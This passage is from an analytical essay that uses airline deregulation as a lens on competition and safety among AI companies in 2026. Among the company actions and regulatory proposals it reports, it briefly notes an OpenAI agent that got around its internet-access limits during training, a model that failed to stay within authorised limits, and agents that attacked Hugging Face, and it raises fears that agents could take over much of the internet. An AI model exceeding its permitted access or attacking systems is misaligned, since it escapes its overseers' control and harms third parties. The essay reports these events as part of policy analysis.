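This makes it hard to write good rules. Amodei defends his earlier preference for transparency laws by arguing that rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the real dangers. Mowshowitz worries that a company could comply with compulsory risk assessments on paper without being careful.

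New technology doesn't always threaten safety, however, as the arrival of jets showed, and newer AI models may also be easier to control than older ones. But an airline could wait until others had shown that a new jet was reliable. A company building the most capable model can't do this, because no other company has built one as capable.

### How the companies have behaved

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company weakening a safety promise under competition. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this, since only a team with a large lead can risk being careful. An airline that reduced its voluntary safety margin still had to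 meet the FAA's minimum standards, while Anthropic was subject to only a few reporting and transparency laws.

OpenAI is the best example of the opposite. On September 20 one of its agents got around limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then paused training, testing and other work with tools for its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal reported that it had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in tests. OpenAI acknowledged in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, that the pause had hurt its competitive position. But it acted only after its agents had attacked another company.

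Anthropic has since slowed down too. It postponed training its next major model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment (how closely the model does what its makers intend). It is also holding back general releases of its most capable models until it can better detect misuse. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile article that quotes Amodei at length. He wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days.

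Anthropic's six-week delay shows that cautious companies risk falling behind. Amodei calls it very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic was holding back. Those models may have been ready, so releasing them wasn't necessarily careless, but a company can't count on its rivals to slow down when it does.

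In public, the companies agree more than they compete. In an essay on September 12, Amodei asked for evaluators inside companies, common limits on the pace of progress in democratic countries, and negotiations with governments such as China's. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. On November 30 Amodei published more detailed proposals for a law, and OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. But eleven weeks after the first essay, Congress had passed no new law, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

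Cooperation between rivals can be illegal. The six companies in the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A company may therefore be sued for joining an agreement while competitors outside it can develop AI faster.

### The hopeful reading

Like people who worry about competition between AI companies, critics of airline deregulation had a plausible theory of how competition would erode safety, but the wave of crashes they predicted never came. Airlines did reduce their safety margin on engine overhauls, apparently without harm. AI companies may likewise drop some voluntary precautions that were doing little good.

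AI companies also have reasons to be careful that airlines lacked. Airlines rarely competed on safety, but Amodei (2026) thinks AI companies can. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and says those companies almost always became more interested in the practices. Job applicants in AI are experts, so they can see differences in safety that airline passengers could not. However, this is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and he gives no figures.

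Foreign competition may also leave more room for caution than companies fear. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held back their releases, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might not narrow much. Limits on the computing power or methods used to build models would shrink the lead more, but probably not eliminate it.

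Slower AI progress would also do harm, just as higher air fares would have led to more road deaths. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is even partly right, a rule that delayed useful models could lead to deaths that would not be counted as AI accidents. Bylow and Savage estimated the number of road deaths, but nobody can yet make a similar estimate for delays in AI.

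### The fearful reading

The reassuring airline results all come from an industry with compulsory safety rules. Where the regulator was weak, as in Indonesia, new and old airlines alike had fatal crashes. AI companies now compete under rules that mostly require disclosure. Most of their other precautions are voluntary, and one company that abandons its promises may be enough to endanger the public, as Amodei argues in proposals described in InfoCom's Greek report *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

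Mowshowitz also questions how much good Amodei's influence does. By building leading models, Anthropic encourages its rivals both to copy its safety practices and to race. If those practices aren't good enough, copying them will not make the industry safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that Anthropic was winning the race for customers and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing the race down. Karpf would not let companies in that position police themselves.

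Some employees are more worried than their managers. Ya Libnan reports that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Amodei rejects a complete halt because authoritarian states might get ahead and because he thinks companies can build AI safely.

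On either reading, safety rules could protect the companies already in the market, as the CAB did. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because big companies can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. The airline record is partial evidence against this concern, because new airlines entered after 1978 despite the cost of meeting the FAA's safety rules. The CAB had kept newcomers out because it judged that the public didn't need them, not because they were unsafe. A limit on how fast companies may improve their AI models would fall between the FAA's rules and the CAB's, since it would restrain competition in order to reduce danger.

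### Where the comparison breaks down

Most people who die in airline crashes are customers, and customers can stop buying tickets. A careless AI company, like a careless trucking firm, could keep its customers happy while endangering other people. Hugging Face, for example, was not using the agents that attacked it. Pressure from customers would therefore do less to keep an AI company careful than it does for an airline.

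The worst possible loss is also larger with AI. An airline crash rarely kills more than a few hundred people. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of AI agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thinks the comparison with aircraft may stop working, perhaps soon, if AI becomes more like nuclear material. A single catastrophe could outweigh decades of ordinary benefits, and averages from earlier years would not predict it.

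There is also no long record to learn from. Large US airlines made 7 million flights a year in the mid-1990s, so a single year without a fatal crash would be good evidence that the risk was below about 1 in 2.3 million per flight. If AI companies had released 50 frontier models without a catastrophe, the risk from each release could still be almost 6 percent, because at that risk there would be a 5 percent chance of getting through all 50 safely. Even this calculation assumes that the 51st model is like the first 50, and companies build each new model to do things the earlier ones couldn't.

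Once the new reporting laws take effect, people studying AI could count incidents, as airline researchers did. Those counts would have the reporting bias that troubled Rose unless every company has to report the same events.
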